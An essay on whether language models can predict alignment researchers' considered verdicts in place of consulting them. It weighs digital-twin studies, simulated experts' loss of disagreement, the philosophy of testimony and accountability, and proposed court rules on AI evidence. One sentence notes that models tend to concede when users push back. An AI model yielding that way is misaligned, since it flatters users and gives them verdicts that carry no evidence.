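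In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and colleagues tried to predict people's slow, careful judgements from their quick ones. Slow judgements are expensive to collect, so they proposed training a model on many quick judgements and only a few slow ones. They collected 25,174 judgements from more than 800 people, who had different amounts of time to think. The tasks were to make rough numerical estimates and to judge whether political statements were true.

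The team tried several standard methods but concluded that its dataset had serious limitations and that a good test of the idea still had to be built. The attempt therefore doesn't settle whether slow judgements are predictable. It also predates today's language models, which contain far more information about the subject matter than the 2018 methods did.

A better test would need people whose slow answers differ from their fast ones by more than chance. If hardly anyone changes their answer, a predictor can do well by repeating the fast one, and if people change at random, no predictor can do better than that. The obvious baseline is therefore the researcher's own fast answer. In LMCA's set of 52 arguments, each human's first ratings were closer to the group's final average than GPT-5's ratings were. However, GPT-5 is now an old model and did not see the humans' first ratings. The humans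 also had an advantage because the average included their own revised ratings.

A more telling experiment would give a current model the item and a researcher's first verdict, then ask it to predict whether the researcher will revise that verdict and in which direction. Both datasets have the necessary scores, because the teams kept those from before and after discussion. There would be less reason to hold the discussions if the model could predict most revisions. If it could predict only the ones that corrected a misreading, the discussions would still be needed for the other revisions.

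### When the order of the questions matters

Predicting a researcher's reflective verdict assumes that reflection would lead her to a single verdict. This holds for an ideal reasoner who treats arguments as evidence. Suppose she starts with even odds on a claim, argument A multiplies her odds by four, and argument B halves them. Her odds become 1 × 4 × ½ = 2, or a probability of about 67%, whichever argument she hears first.

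Real people may respond to arguments differently once they have taken a side. A hypothetical researcher moves halfway towards the probability an argument supports, but dismisses the argument if that probability is more than 0.5 away from her own. She starts at 0.5 on the claim that a predictive system will stay free of goals. Argument A, which supports 0.9, is that the system's training never rewards it for influencing the world. Argument B, which supports 0.1, is that accurate prediction is itself a lasting goal.

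| Order | After one argument | After both | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.7 | 0.7 | close to 0.9 |
| B, then A | 0.3 | 0.3 | close to 0.1 |

If she hears A first, B is 0.6 away from her view when she hears it, and she dismisses it. The reverse happens if she hears B first. Each further round takes her closer to the argument she accepted, so she ends up near 0.9 or near 0.1 depending on which argument she heard first, and longer reflection makes the difference larger. If she never dismissed an argument and always moved halfway towards it, she would keep swinging between about 0.63 after hearing A and 0.37 after hearing B.

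These rules are oversimplified, but the proposal ratings offer a small test of whether discussion leads people to the same considered verdict. Two pairs discussed each question separately. If discussion had this effect, the pairs should have agreed more often afterwards, but overall they agreed slightly less. Perhaps 12 minutes was too short, or the proposals were too similar for there to be a right answer. The strong-confidence ratings did move closer together, so discussion may lead to a shared verdict on some questions, even if it doesn't on most.

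Someone who asks a model to predict a researcher's verdict after reflection therefore has to specify the kind of reflection, including which objections the researcher hears, in what order, and for how long. A model can easily predict the outcome for many different orders. The user can report one number if the predictions cluster, but should report the range if they run from 0.1 to 0.9. Checking these predictions against real researchers is harder, because each researcher can hear an argument for the first time only once. But a team could randomly assign researchers to different orders and compare the groups' final verdicts.

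## What about questions that no researcher has judged?

Predicting how a researcher's view would develop is hard even when her earlier verdict is on record. It is harder when no researcher has judged the question, because the predictor has to extrapolate from other cases in the written record, which is a skewed sample of what researchers think.

### What the record leaves out

A few prolific authors can dominate the record. If one researcher has published 200 posts and 50 others have published two each, one person wrote two thirds of the posts but makes up only 2% of the researchers. The ratings that a predictor might learn from are also lopsided. One researcher supplied many of the labels in the proposal test, and another supplied most of the ratings in LMCA. A user can tell a predictor to count each researcher equally, but it will still have only two posts from which to infer the views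 of each of the 50 less prolific researchers.

People also rarely write about ideas they have rejected. Suppose four of 20 researchers like a proposal, and half of those four write about it, but only one in twenty of the others do. On average this produces two favourable texts and 0.8 unfavourable ones, so 71% of the texts favour a proposal that 20% of the researchers like. Public controversies can bias the record the other way, because critics then have more reason to write. A predictor could correct for either bias if it knew how often people publish each kind of view, but published texts don't contain that information. Private doubts are even harder to recover. A researcher may tell a colleague that her project probably won't work long before she writes this down, if she ever does.

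Views also change after a model's training data end. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) asked seven older models to simulate yearly surveys of staff in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. None of the models tracked how the real answers changed between 2017 and 2025. Their answers matched the real ones equally poorly for years before and after the training data ended, so missing data can't be the whole explanation. The models seem to have described the profession in much the same way whichever year the prompt specified.

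### Three ways for a question to be new

Some questions about new AI systems are old questions in new words. For example, a regulator might ask whether a company's safety case can treat "attempts by a forecasting model to influence events" as negligible. Researcher R would recognise this as a question researchers have already argued about, which is whether a system trained only to predict will stay free of goals. A predictor might give too much weight to the words "safety case" and "negligible", which often appear near cautious statements, and predict that R would say "no" when R's published views imply "yes".

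Other questions combine familiar considerations in a way that nobody has discussed. Suppose R has written that a forecasting system is fairly safe if its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers, and that agents learn to exploit whatever scores them. A developer wants to use a forecasting system to score an agent during training, and then retrain the system on records of what the agent does. A predictor might count one point in favour and one against, and give an answer near 50%. R would probably notice that the system's answers now shape the data it later trains on, which removes her reason for trusting it. The record will always have gaps like this, because 30 considerations form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three.

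The hardest questions require a concept that nobody has introduced. For example, before researchers described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, a developer could have asked whether a model that matches every human label is safe to rely on. A predictor trained on the writing of the time would probably have raised worries about wrong labels or too little data. To identify the problem, it would have had to invent the distinction between a model that outputs its own belief and one that outputs what a person would say, which was missing from that writing.

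Most researchers would also have given the old answer at the time, so it would have been a correct prediction of their first reaction, but not of the verdict they reached once somebody had explained the distinction to them.

### Imitating Daniel Dennett

Some people in the alignment community have proposed collecting everything a researcher has written, training the best available language model further on it, and repeating the training with each better model. One suggested test was for researchers to compare the model's answers with their own.

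Philosophers had already tried something similar with Daniel Dennett, who wrote about minds and machines for decades. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on his works in March 2022. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, collecting four answers to each from the model without picking the best ones. They then asked 425 participants to identify Dennett's answer among the five.

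Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The 25 experts on Dennett's work succeeded 51% of the time, well below the 80% that the team had expected, and readers of philosophy blogs managed 48%. On two of the ten questions, experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. If an expert either recognised Dennett's answer or guessed at random, the probability k of recognising it satisfies

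k + (1 − k) / 5 = 0.51,

which gives k ≈ 0.39. GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, which might well be harder to tell apart from Dennett.

But a model can imitate a person convincingly without predicting their verdicts. One question in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* was whether anyone could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett replied that today's smart machines don't have beliefs, because they can't act on them as autonomous agents. Of the model's answers, the one participants chose most often contradicted his verdict. Participants could judge an answer by its style, examples and choice of opponents, all of which may be right when the verdict is wrong. Four answers could all sound like Dennett even if some said "yes" and others said "no". Conversely, a blunt "no" might be easy to identify as the model's and still predict his verdict correctly.

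To test prediction, somebody would have to reduce each answer to a verdict and count how many matched Dennett's. The experts' results do show how hard prediction is for people. They knew Dennett's work well, but in about half of the cases they thought an answer he hadn't written was more likely to be his.

### Predicting individuals on new questions

Larger studies have since compared answers directly, using digital twins, which are language models given detailed information about one person and asked to answer new questions as that person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarises encouraging early results. Twins based on interviews predicted answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, with a normalised accuracy of 0.83, compared with 0.74 for models given only people's demographics. Normalised accuracy is the twin's accuracy divided by people's accuracy in reproducing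 their own earlier answers. Twins in another project, Twin-2K-500, were based on 2,058 Americans' answers to about 500 questions and reached 0.88.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the people behind Twin-2K-500 to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. They defined accuracy as

1 − (average distance between twin and person) / (range of the scale).

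If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. The researchers also calculated the correlation between twins' and people's answers to the same question, which shows whether the twins put people in the right order.

| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
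| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A model given no information about the person almost matched the accuracy of 0.748, and the full twins' advantage over demographics was too small to distinguish from chance. Their correlation was better, but 0.197 still accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Other models and settings raised the correlation to 0.232 at best.

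The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers of the model given no information about the people the twins represented than to the answers of those people. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. If the same holds among alignment researchers, a predictor will be least reliable for those with unusual views.

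One of the studies by Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, which is people's tendency to keep whichever option applies if they do nothing. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but didn't reproduce it in a newly designed one, probably because the models had been trained on text about the classic experiment.

The twins did better on averages. Their mean answer was typically about 0.35 standard deviations from the people's mean, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying about ten people. That may be enough for a rough idea of general opinion.

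A predictor could learn from researchers' writing, which might help more than questionnaire answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's answers to a personality questionnaire from their writing. In many configurations, the predictions stayed close to the population average or to the model's default. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only certain models and traits showed clear improvements. When most people score near the middle, predicting the middle for everyone gives a low average error without any knowledge of individuals.

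### Simulated experts agree too much

Experts have firmer and more coherent views on their own subjects than most people have on survey questions, so they might be easier to simulate. In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) used a survey in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated their agreement with 30 statements about science and reality, such as "Electrons exist". They had GPT-3.5, another old model, impersonate each participant. They gave the model only the field, type of work and years of experience of each physicist, but they gave it each philosopher's declared position in the debate.

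The average ratings of the simulated and real groups differed by 8.4 points out of 100 for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. The model couldn't have memorised the results, because the survey came out after it did. However, the standard deviations of the simulated ratings were 12 to 15 points smaller than those of the real ratings. Real ratings often clustered at one end of the scale or spread evenly across it, while the simulated ones formed a bell curve around a moderate value. The simulated experts were also more consistent than the real ones, and could be a poor match for the individuals they simulated.

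In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) tested seven models on data from 277 professional philosophers and found a similar loss of disagreement, partly because the models gave specialists in the same field very similar views. According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), the simulated philosophers' answers in Shi and Haupt's study were also too strongly correlated across questions, and further training only partly corrected this. In alignment, a model might predict that everyone who studies the inner workings of models trusts that approach as a safety check, and so miss the specialist who has good reasons not to.

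*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) offers a plausible explanation, which is that training for accuracy favours the dominant view in a group. Suppose 70% of researchers would say "yes" to a question, and a predictor has no information about which ones. If it predicts "yes" for everybody, it is right 70% of the time. If it predicts "yes" for a random 70% of them, it reproduces the real split but is right only

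0.7² + 0.3² = 58%

of the time. A developer who selects predictors by their agreement rate with individuals will therefore tend to choose ones that leave out minority views.

Users could avoid this by asking for the percentage of researchers who would give each answer, but that can introduce a different distortion. When Giarimpampa and colleagues tried this with a survey of 20 security practitioners, the models reproduced the general shape of the results but gave rare answers too much weight.

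### Can a model learn a researcher's principles?

Defenders of prediction can reply that alignment researchers publish their reasons, which survey participants rarely do. A model can apply those reasons to a case the researcher hasn't discussed. That would be much harder if the model had only her answers to 500 questions about personality and spending.

Some results suggest that models can generalise in this way. In the General Social Survey test, the interviews led to better predictions than demographics did, and *Synthetic Personalities* reports that Centaur, a model trained on human behaviour, generalised to new people, tasks and domains. But when Peng and colleagues based their twins on Centaur, it did worse than GPT-4.1. They suggest that this may be because of its older base model or the way they formatted the questions. *Synthetic Personalities* also cites evidence that the training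 companies give models after the initial phase makes them match human behaviour less well. A model trained for prediction might therefore do better than current chat models.

Principles are most useful when a new question differs only in wording from one that a researcher has already judged. When a question combines considerations in a new way, two of her principles may conflict, and she may not know which matters more to her until she considers that question.

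A proper test would use both familiar and new questions, and would measure two agreement rates on each. Let A be the predictor's agreement with researchers and H the researchers' agreement with one another. The relevant quantity is

D = (A<sub>familiar</sub> − A<sub>new</sub>) − (H<sub>familiar</sub> − H<sub>new</sub>).

For example, if the predictor's agreement falls from 75% to 60% and the researchers' falls from 77% to 70%, D is 15 − 7 = 8 percentage points. If researchers have an advantage on new questions, D should be clearly above zero. If both rates fell equally, new questions would just be harder for both the predictor and the researchers.

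The digital-twin studies don't measure D. The twins' accuracy was 0.72 in the original Twin-2K-500 test and 0.748 on the new questions, but the two sets of questions were different. The model given no information about the person scored 0.734 on the new questions, so losing insight into individuals would hardly have lowered this kind of accuracy.

### When a predictor reports that it doesn't know

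A predictor could give a confidence level with each answer and leave the uncertain cases to people. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested twins of crowd workers, who complete small online tasks for pay. The system accepted a twin's answer only if the model gave it a probability above 75%. This covered 51.1% of the questions, and the workers answered the rest. The study found the twins highly accurate, which it could check because the workers had also given their own answers.

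Without such answers, even a predictor with a good record can be badly overconfident on new questions. Suppose that 90% of a test set consists of familiar questions, on which the predictor is right 84% of the time. On the remaining 10%, which are new, it is right 44% of the time. Its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.44 = 80%.

If the predictor always has 80% confidence, it looks perfectly calibrated because its confidence matches how often it is right overall, but its confidence on new questions is almost twice its accuracy on them. A test set with only familiar questions wouldn't reveal this problem.

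Testing new questions separately would reveal this. About 30 questions with real verdicts are enough to distinguish 80% accuracy from 60% fairly reliably. However, questions that need a new concept may have so little in common that success on 30 of them is only weak evidence of success on the next.

A predictor can give stable answers and still be wrong about what researchers would say. In the survey of 20 practitioners, each model returned nearly identical percentages across ten runs, but most models were far from the human percentages. Instability is more informative, because a predicted verdict that changes with the question's wording can't be reliable.

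A dedicated "no prediction" signal would help only if it indicated ignorance. LawZero's Scientist AI design includes such a signal, but that signal means that releasing an answer could cause harm.

### A researcher may have no answer ready either

A researcher who has never considered a question forms a view only when somebody asks, and might form a different one a week later. People aren't fully consistent even on ordinary survey questions. The figures for Twin-2K-500 imply that people reproduced their own earlier answers with an accuracy of about 0.72 / 0.88 ≈ 0.82. Dennett had thought about his subjects for decades and still wished afterwards that he had added a sentence to one of his answers. Participants in the survey of physicists and philosophers were told to follow their immediate inclination, because words like "truth" can mean many things.

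This weakens the case for asking. If R would say "yes" on 60 days out of 100, no predictor can be right about her answer on a random day more than 60% of the time. A predictor that gave a 60% chance of "yes" would describe her state of mind better than her single answer. Her first answer may also come from the same quick comparison with older cases that a model would make, and if so, it has no special authority.

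But she can keep working on the question after her first answer, and realise the next day that the forecasting system in the developer's plan will train on the results of its own answers. A model can also spend longer on a question, but she can draw on the doubts, failed experiments and recent changes of mind that are missing from the record. Her answer then becomes part of the record, so the next question of this kind is no longer entirely new.

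Asking several researchers separately also shows how much they disagree. Simulated experts tend to disagree less than real ones. Asking the researchers again a week later, before they have discussed the question, shows how firm their verdicts are. If their answers differ widely and most of them change within the week, the field doesn't yet have a view that a model could predict.

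## Who answers for a predicted verdict?

If researcher R tells a developer that a safety plan is sound and the plan fails, people can hold her responsible for what she said. If a model only predicted that R would call the plan sound, she can fairly reply that she never said so. Whoever built the predictor or relied on it can take on much of the responsibility instead, but they would usually be answering for a different claim from the one R would have made.

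### Reasons, names and consequences

"Accountability" can mean that a researcher is able to defend her verdict with reasons, that she has put her name to it, or that she will lose something if it proves wrong. People often have one of these without the others. An anonymous reviewer gives reasons but doesn't sign them. Someone who signs an open letter may not be able to defend every sentence in it. An insurer pays for a loss without knowing much about what caused it.

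The forum post *Information vs Assurance* gives an example of accepting consequences in contract law. A seller who "represents" that a house contains no asbestos states a fact and also becomes liable for the damage if the statement is false, including the cost of removing the asbestos. The post claims that people often understand everyday statements and predictions similarly, as claims with some insurance attached.

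The table applies the three meanings to a prediction that R would approve a plan.

| | The prediction itself | The predictor's developer | The person relying on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | The model can write some, but they may not be what produced the prediction | Can show how often the predictor has been right | Can adopt the reasons and defend them |
| Name | R's name, without R's agreement | Can sign a claim about the predictor's accuracy | Can sign the decision |
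| Consequences | None for the model | Can promise compensation or lose customers | Can lose money, a job or standing |

The developer can publish test results to defend the claim that R would approve the plan. Only someone who understands the plan can defend the claim that it is sound. R could do this under questioning, and could withdraw her approval if she lost the argument. A model can also concede, but models tend to concede when users push back, so its concession may not be evidence about the plan or about R. The person relying on the prediction could learn to defend the plan themselves, but they would then need R's predicted approval less.

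Consequences are easier to transfer, but they only influence a judgement if somebody is likely to discover the mistake. Suppose a discovered mistake would cost R as much as losing 50 hours of work, and an hour of checking would reduce her chance of being wrong from 20% to 10%. If d is the probability that a mistake comes to light, the check saves her an expected

0.1 × d × 50 = 5d hours.

It is therefore worthwhile only if d is above 20%. People may never find out who was right about a conceptual question. R may still check because she cares about the answer, but the risk of being proved wrong gives her little reason to. Her colleagues can see immediately whether she agrees with them, so an unpopular verdict is riskier for her than a false one.

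### What an assurance adds to evidence

In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, the philosopher Richard Moran argues that telling somebody something is different from giving them evidence. A speaker who tells you a plan is sound freely takes responsibility for the truth of what she says, and on Moran's account this is what makes her words a reason to believe it.

Suppose a developer finds R's private notes, in which she has written that the plan is sound. The notes are good evidence of what R believes, and the developer can decide how much weight to give her belief. But R hasn't told anyone that the plan is sound, and she may not have meant for others to act on a first impression. A predicted verdict is like the notes, except that the developer also can't be sure what R would have written.

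Edward Hinchman's *Telling as Inviting to Trust* similarly distinguishes confronting people with evidence from inviting their trust. A speaker who invites trust shares responsibility for what the listener then believes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Moran and Benjamin McMyler also argue from the listener's right to complain if the statement turns out to be false. The developer would have this right against R if R had vouched for the plan, but not after reading R's notes or a prediction.

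None of this makes the plan more likely to be sound. Moran accepts that an assurance is a good reason for belief only if other conditions hold, such as the speaker being sincere and having taken proper care. In *The Assurance View of Testimony*, Schmitt uses this to attack Moran's comparison between assuring and promising. If R carelessly promises to weed a garden, she is still bound to do it and the owner still has a good reason to rely on her, but if she carelessly assures him that it rained in Portland, he has no good reason to believe it. Schmitt grants that an assurance can give somebody a practical reason to trust the speaker, but says it is not enough to give them a reason to think the statement is true.

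*The Epistemology of Testimonial Trust* describes the resulting dilemma. If an assurance were enough by itself, an unreliable speaker could create reasons for belief just by giving one. If it works only when the speaker is reliable, her reliability seems to fully explain why the listener has reason to believe her, and the assurance looks redundant.

For someone who cares only about accuracy, a perfect predictor of R is therefore as good as R, provided that R would give the same verdict whether or not anyone held her to it. If she is right about 80% of such plans, so is the predictor. But if she knows that the developer will act on her word, she may spend an afternoon on each plan, find mistakes she would otherwise have missed, and be right 90% of the time.

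A predictor trained on such careful verdicts would still have to find the mistake in a new plan by itself, because nobody would have spent an afternoon checking it. So even if only accuracy matters, an assurance is worth having if taking responsibility makes people judge better, which experiments could test. An assurance also gives people something a more accurate predictor wouldn't, a right to complain, which determines who has to explain, apologise or pay after a failure.

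### Why a judge isn't predicting judges

A similar dispute in legal philosophy began with Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), he defined the law as predictions of what courts will in fact do. He was thinking of a lawyer's client, who wants to know whether a court will make him pay and may not care whether it should.

H. L. A. Hart replied in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that this can't describe what the judge is doing. A judge who punishes somebody for breaking a rule uses the rule as a guide and treats the breach as a reason to punish him. A spectator could use the rule to predict that she and her colleagues will probably punish him, but she isn't using it that way. If she asked only what judges would decide, she would be trying to reach her decision by predicting her own behaviour.

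Researchers on a safety panel are in the judge's position. Their job is to decide whether the plan is sound, and a forecast of their own answers can't tell them that. If they start relying on such forecasts, it also becomes harder to test the predictor. Let m be the average probability that they would give on their own reasoning, p the predictor's forecast, and w the weight they give to the forecast. Their reported average is

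(1 − w)m + wp.

Suppose researchers would have concluded 0.4 by themselves (m = 0.4), but they see a forecast of 0.7 (p = 0.7) and give it 90% of the weight (w = 0.9). They then report 0.67. The forecast seems to be only 3 percentage points off, but it is 30 points away from what they would have concluded without it. If they defer completely (w = 1), every forecast comes true and none of them contains any information about the plan.

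Hart's argument shows that somebody has to judge on the merits, but not that they have to every time. Judges themselves sometimes predict. When a US federal court must apply state law on a point that the state's highest court hasn't decided, the federal judges usually predict how that court would rule. In most states they can instead send the question to that court and wait for an answer, a process called certification. A federal prediction can decide the case at hand, but it doesn't settle the state's law, and federal courts abandon it if the state's highest court later rules differently.

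A developer could treat predicted verdicts the same way, acting on them where necessary and dropping them once researchers have given their own answer. The developer would still be making the decision, and couldn't hand it over to a prediction of what someone else would decide.

### When accountability improves judgement

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed psychological experiments in which some participants learn that they will have to justify their judgements to somebody, and others expect to remain anonymous. They concluded that accountability makes people think harder and more self-critically only when they learn about it before forming an opinion and don't know what their audience thinks. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason for asking, and care about accuracy and how people reached their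 judgement rather than about a particular result.

Without these conditions, people find easier ways to cope. In an experiment Tetlock published in 1983, participants who expected to explain their political views to a liberal or a conservative stated views closer to that listener's. Participants who didn't know the listener's views thought about the issues in more complex ways. Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger (1989) found that people who learned they were accountable only after they had committed themselves mostly looked for ways to defend what they had said.

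Thinking harder can also make a judgement worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) asked people to predict students' grades from a useful fact, such as hours spent studying, mixed with irrelevant details. Participants who had to justify their predictions gave more weight to all the information, including the irrelevant details.

Alignment researchers often don't meet the conditions under which accountability helps. The field is small enough that a researcher usually knows what her audience thinks, and if she has published on a question, she has already committed herself to a position. Asking her to justify that position is likely to produce a better defence of it. Her verdict is also easy to predict in that case, so accountability probably adds least where a predictor is most accurate. Accountability should help more with a new question, if she knows before reading it that she will have to explain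 her reasoning to a competent person whose opinion she doesn't know.

Later work is more favourable to judging people by results. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. Accountable forecasters were more accurate than the others, and those who answered for their results did better than those who answered for their reasoning. The gap grew over time. But forecasters who answered for their reasoning shared more useful knowledge, which improved other people's accuracy. Conceptual questions have no results to score, so people can only be held accountable for their reasoning. This is the less effective kind of accountability, but the knowledge sharing it encourages is the benefit that matters most in a consultation.

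Accountability can also improve the judgement of the person who relies on a machine. Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) had participants perform a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors caused by relying on the aid. This supports making the user of a predicted verdict answer for the decision, but it doesn't show that the user could spot a mistake only an alignment researcher would recognise.

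### Rules that require a person

Scientific journals have already had to decide whether a machine can answer for a text. In January 2023, after several papers had listed ChatGPT as an author, *Nature* announced that it wouldn't accept a language model as one because a model can't be accountable for the work, as an author must be. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors made a similar recommendation later that year. Its rules require every author to agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, including making sure that somebody investigates doubts about its accuracy. Authors may use AI tools if they disclose this and take responsibility for the result.

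These policies apply however accurate the tool is. They would bar even a chatbot that never made a mistake from being an author but allow a careless person, because editors can write to that person when a reader finds an error.

US courts have considered letting evidence of accuracy replace a human expert, at least in rare cases. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires an expert's testimony to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts, and apply reliable methods reliably to the case. A party might avoid these requirements by presenting an AI system's output without an expert, perhaps through a witness who ran the system but doesn't know how it works. The proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standards to such output.

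The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised its draft after mixed public comments. Some commentators wanted to require an expert in every case, and others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough. Under the revised draft, a party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the court could accept other proof, such as convincing tests that show a low error rate.

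The committee still worried that lawyers at trial cannot cross-examine an AI process as they can a human expert. The opposing side could still call its own expert or point to times the system had contradicted itself. The draft note also suggests that judges consider warning the jury not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

A predicted verdict would have trouble meeting the draft's standards. Among other things, a court would consider whether people independent of the developer had evaluated the system, whether others could reproduce its output, and whether anyone had validated it in circumstances similar enough to the case. A developer could arrange an independent evaluation and keep the records needed to reproduce the output. Validation is much harder for a question that no researcher has judged, and the best model in the test on research proposals matched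 only 60% of researchers' choices, so its error rate plainly wasn't low. Even a successful expert witness would be answering for how the predictor works, and might have no view on the question put to it.

Rule 707 isn't in force and may never be. The committee decided in May 2026 not to advance it, and the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee above it sent the proposal back for more study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that invited experts at a meeting in Boston on 15 October struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By 3 November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) described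 officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's project on AI rules.

Courts have found it easier to make rules about the documents that lawyers submit. *In A First, 10th Circuit Addresses AI With New Rules* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the Tenth Circuit now requires human review of all submissions, the first such rule on AI from a federal appeals court. A court can enforce such a rule without assessing a system's reliability.

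### Saying what R would approve

A statement such as "R would approve this plan" also affects R, who may never have seen the plan. Medical journal editors are cautious even about acknowledgements, which are a much weaker kind of attribution. They advise authors to get written permission from everyone they thank in a paper, because readers may infer that those people endorse its conclusions.

Scholars attribute views to people without asking them. A philosopher may write that Kant would have rejected a certain argument, and a critic may say that Bengio's published assumptions commit him to a conclusion he hasn't drawn. But these writers normally sign their interpretations and cite the passages that support them, so readers can check the passages and a living author can reply to a named critic. A prediction that carries only R's name gives readers no passages to check and R no named person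 to reply to.

This problem is bigger because predictions are easy to make. A company that predicted the verdicts of 50 named researchers on ten plans would make 500 attributions. If its predictor was right 80% of the time, about 100 would be false. R would have to find and correct the false ones about her. If she didn't, later models might learn from them that she had approved the plans.

A correct prediction can also harm R. She may have kept quiet because she was unsure, because she had promised confidentiality, or because her employer would object. A better predictor would make fewer false attributions but would reveal more of what she had chosen not to say.

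Daniel Dennett gave researchers permission to train GPT-3 on his works, but he later argued in *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (2023) that passing off AI systems as real people should be a crime, like passing counterfeit money. A clearly labelled prediction isn't a counterfeit, but people who repeat it can drop the label. Reporting only the predicted percentage of researchers who would approve avoids most of the problem, unless the group is so small that readers can guess who is in it.

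### Pressure from an employer

Naming a researcher makes it easier to question her, but also to pressure her. Many alignment researchers work for the companies whose systems they would judge. At Anthropic, for example, employees' survey answers helped decide whether a model had reached a safety threshold. The pressure may continue after researchers leave a company. In 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then released former employees from these agreements and said it had never taken back anyone's equity.

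An experiment with forensic experts shows that working for one side can change a professional judgement even without threats. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution group tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. The effect was stronger on the scale that left more to the expert's judgement, which is a bad sign for conceptual questions, where almost everything depends on judgement.

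Using a predictor doesn't remove this bias. If R has written about her employer's systems only in public and under her own name, a model that learns from those texts will predict what R says under those conditions. A user could ask what R would say anonymously, but there may be no anonymous answers to check the prediction against.

The company may also run the predictor itself. Suppose it tries ten wordings of a question about an unsound plan, each with an independent 20% chance of returning approval. The chance that at least one does is

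1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 89%.

The wordings won't be fully independent, so the real figure would be lower, but the company could keep trying and report only the favourable answer. It could also pressure ten researchers, but they would know and might tell somebody. An outside evaluator could prevent selective reporting by fixing the model, the wording and the number of runs in advance and publishing every answer.

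With real researchers, a survey can reduce the pressure by making each answer deniable. In one version of a method that the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, each person secretly rolls a die before answering. Anyone who rolls a one says "yes", anyone who rolls a six says "no", and everybody else answers truthfully. If π is the share of researchers whose true answer is "yes", the expected share of "yes" answers is

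1/6 + (2/3)π.

Suppose a company asks 30 researchers whether its new system is too dangerous to release, and nine say "yes". That is 30%, so the estimate of π is 20%. We would expect more than half of the "yes" answers to come from the die, which protects the researchers who meant it. The die also makes the estimate less precise, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points, compared with 7 if everyone had answered directly and honestly. The company also can't ask any of the nine to defend her answer, because she may have said "yes" only because she rolled a one.

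## When is it worth asking, and how can the two be combined?

Researchers' time is expensive, and protecting them from pressure can make their answers less precise or harder to question. For many decisions a prediction is good enough. It is worth asking researchers when

expected loss without asking − expected loss after hearing the answer > cost of asking.

The left side is zero if no possible answer would change the decision.

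### A reading list and a safety argument

Suppose a team will read 200 proposals and wants to know which to read first. A model can rank them for about $28. If the ranking is bad, the team reads a weak proposal too early and loses about six minutes, or $10 of a researcher's time. Asking another researcher whether the proposal deserves an early look would also take about six minutes. Even a perfect answer would save only as much time as it took to get, so the team should use the model's ranking.

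Suppose a developer has to decide whether a conceptual argument for a system's safety holds. A model predicts that researchers would accept the argument, but the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that it fails. If it fails, releasing the system would do $100 million of harm. Holding back a safe system would cost $20 million. Without more information, the developer should release the system, because the expected loss from releasing it is 0.1 × $100 million = $10 million, compared with 0.9 × $20 million = $18 million for holding it back.

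Five researchers could each study the argument for a week, at a total cost of $20,000. Suppose that, among arguments the predictor has approved, they would reject 60% of those that fail and 10% of those that hold. If the developer follows their verdict, the expected loss is

0.1 × 0.4 × $100 million + 0.9 × 0.1 × $20 million = $5.8 million.

Asking therefore saves $4.2 million, or 210 times its cost. It would save nothing if the researchers caught fewer than 18% of failed arguments, because the developer would then do better to release the system even after a rejection.

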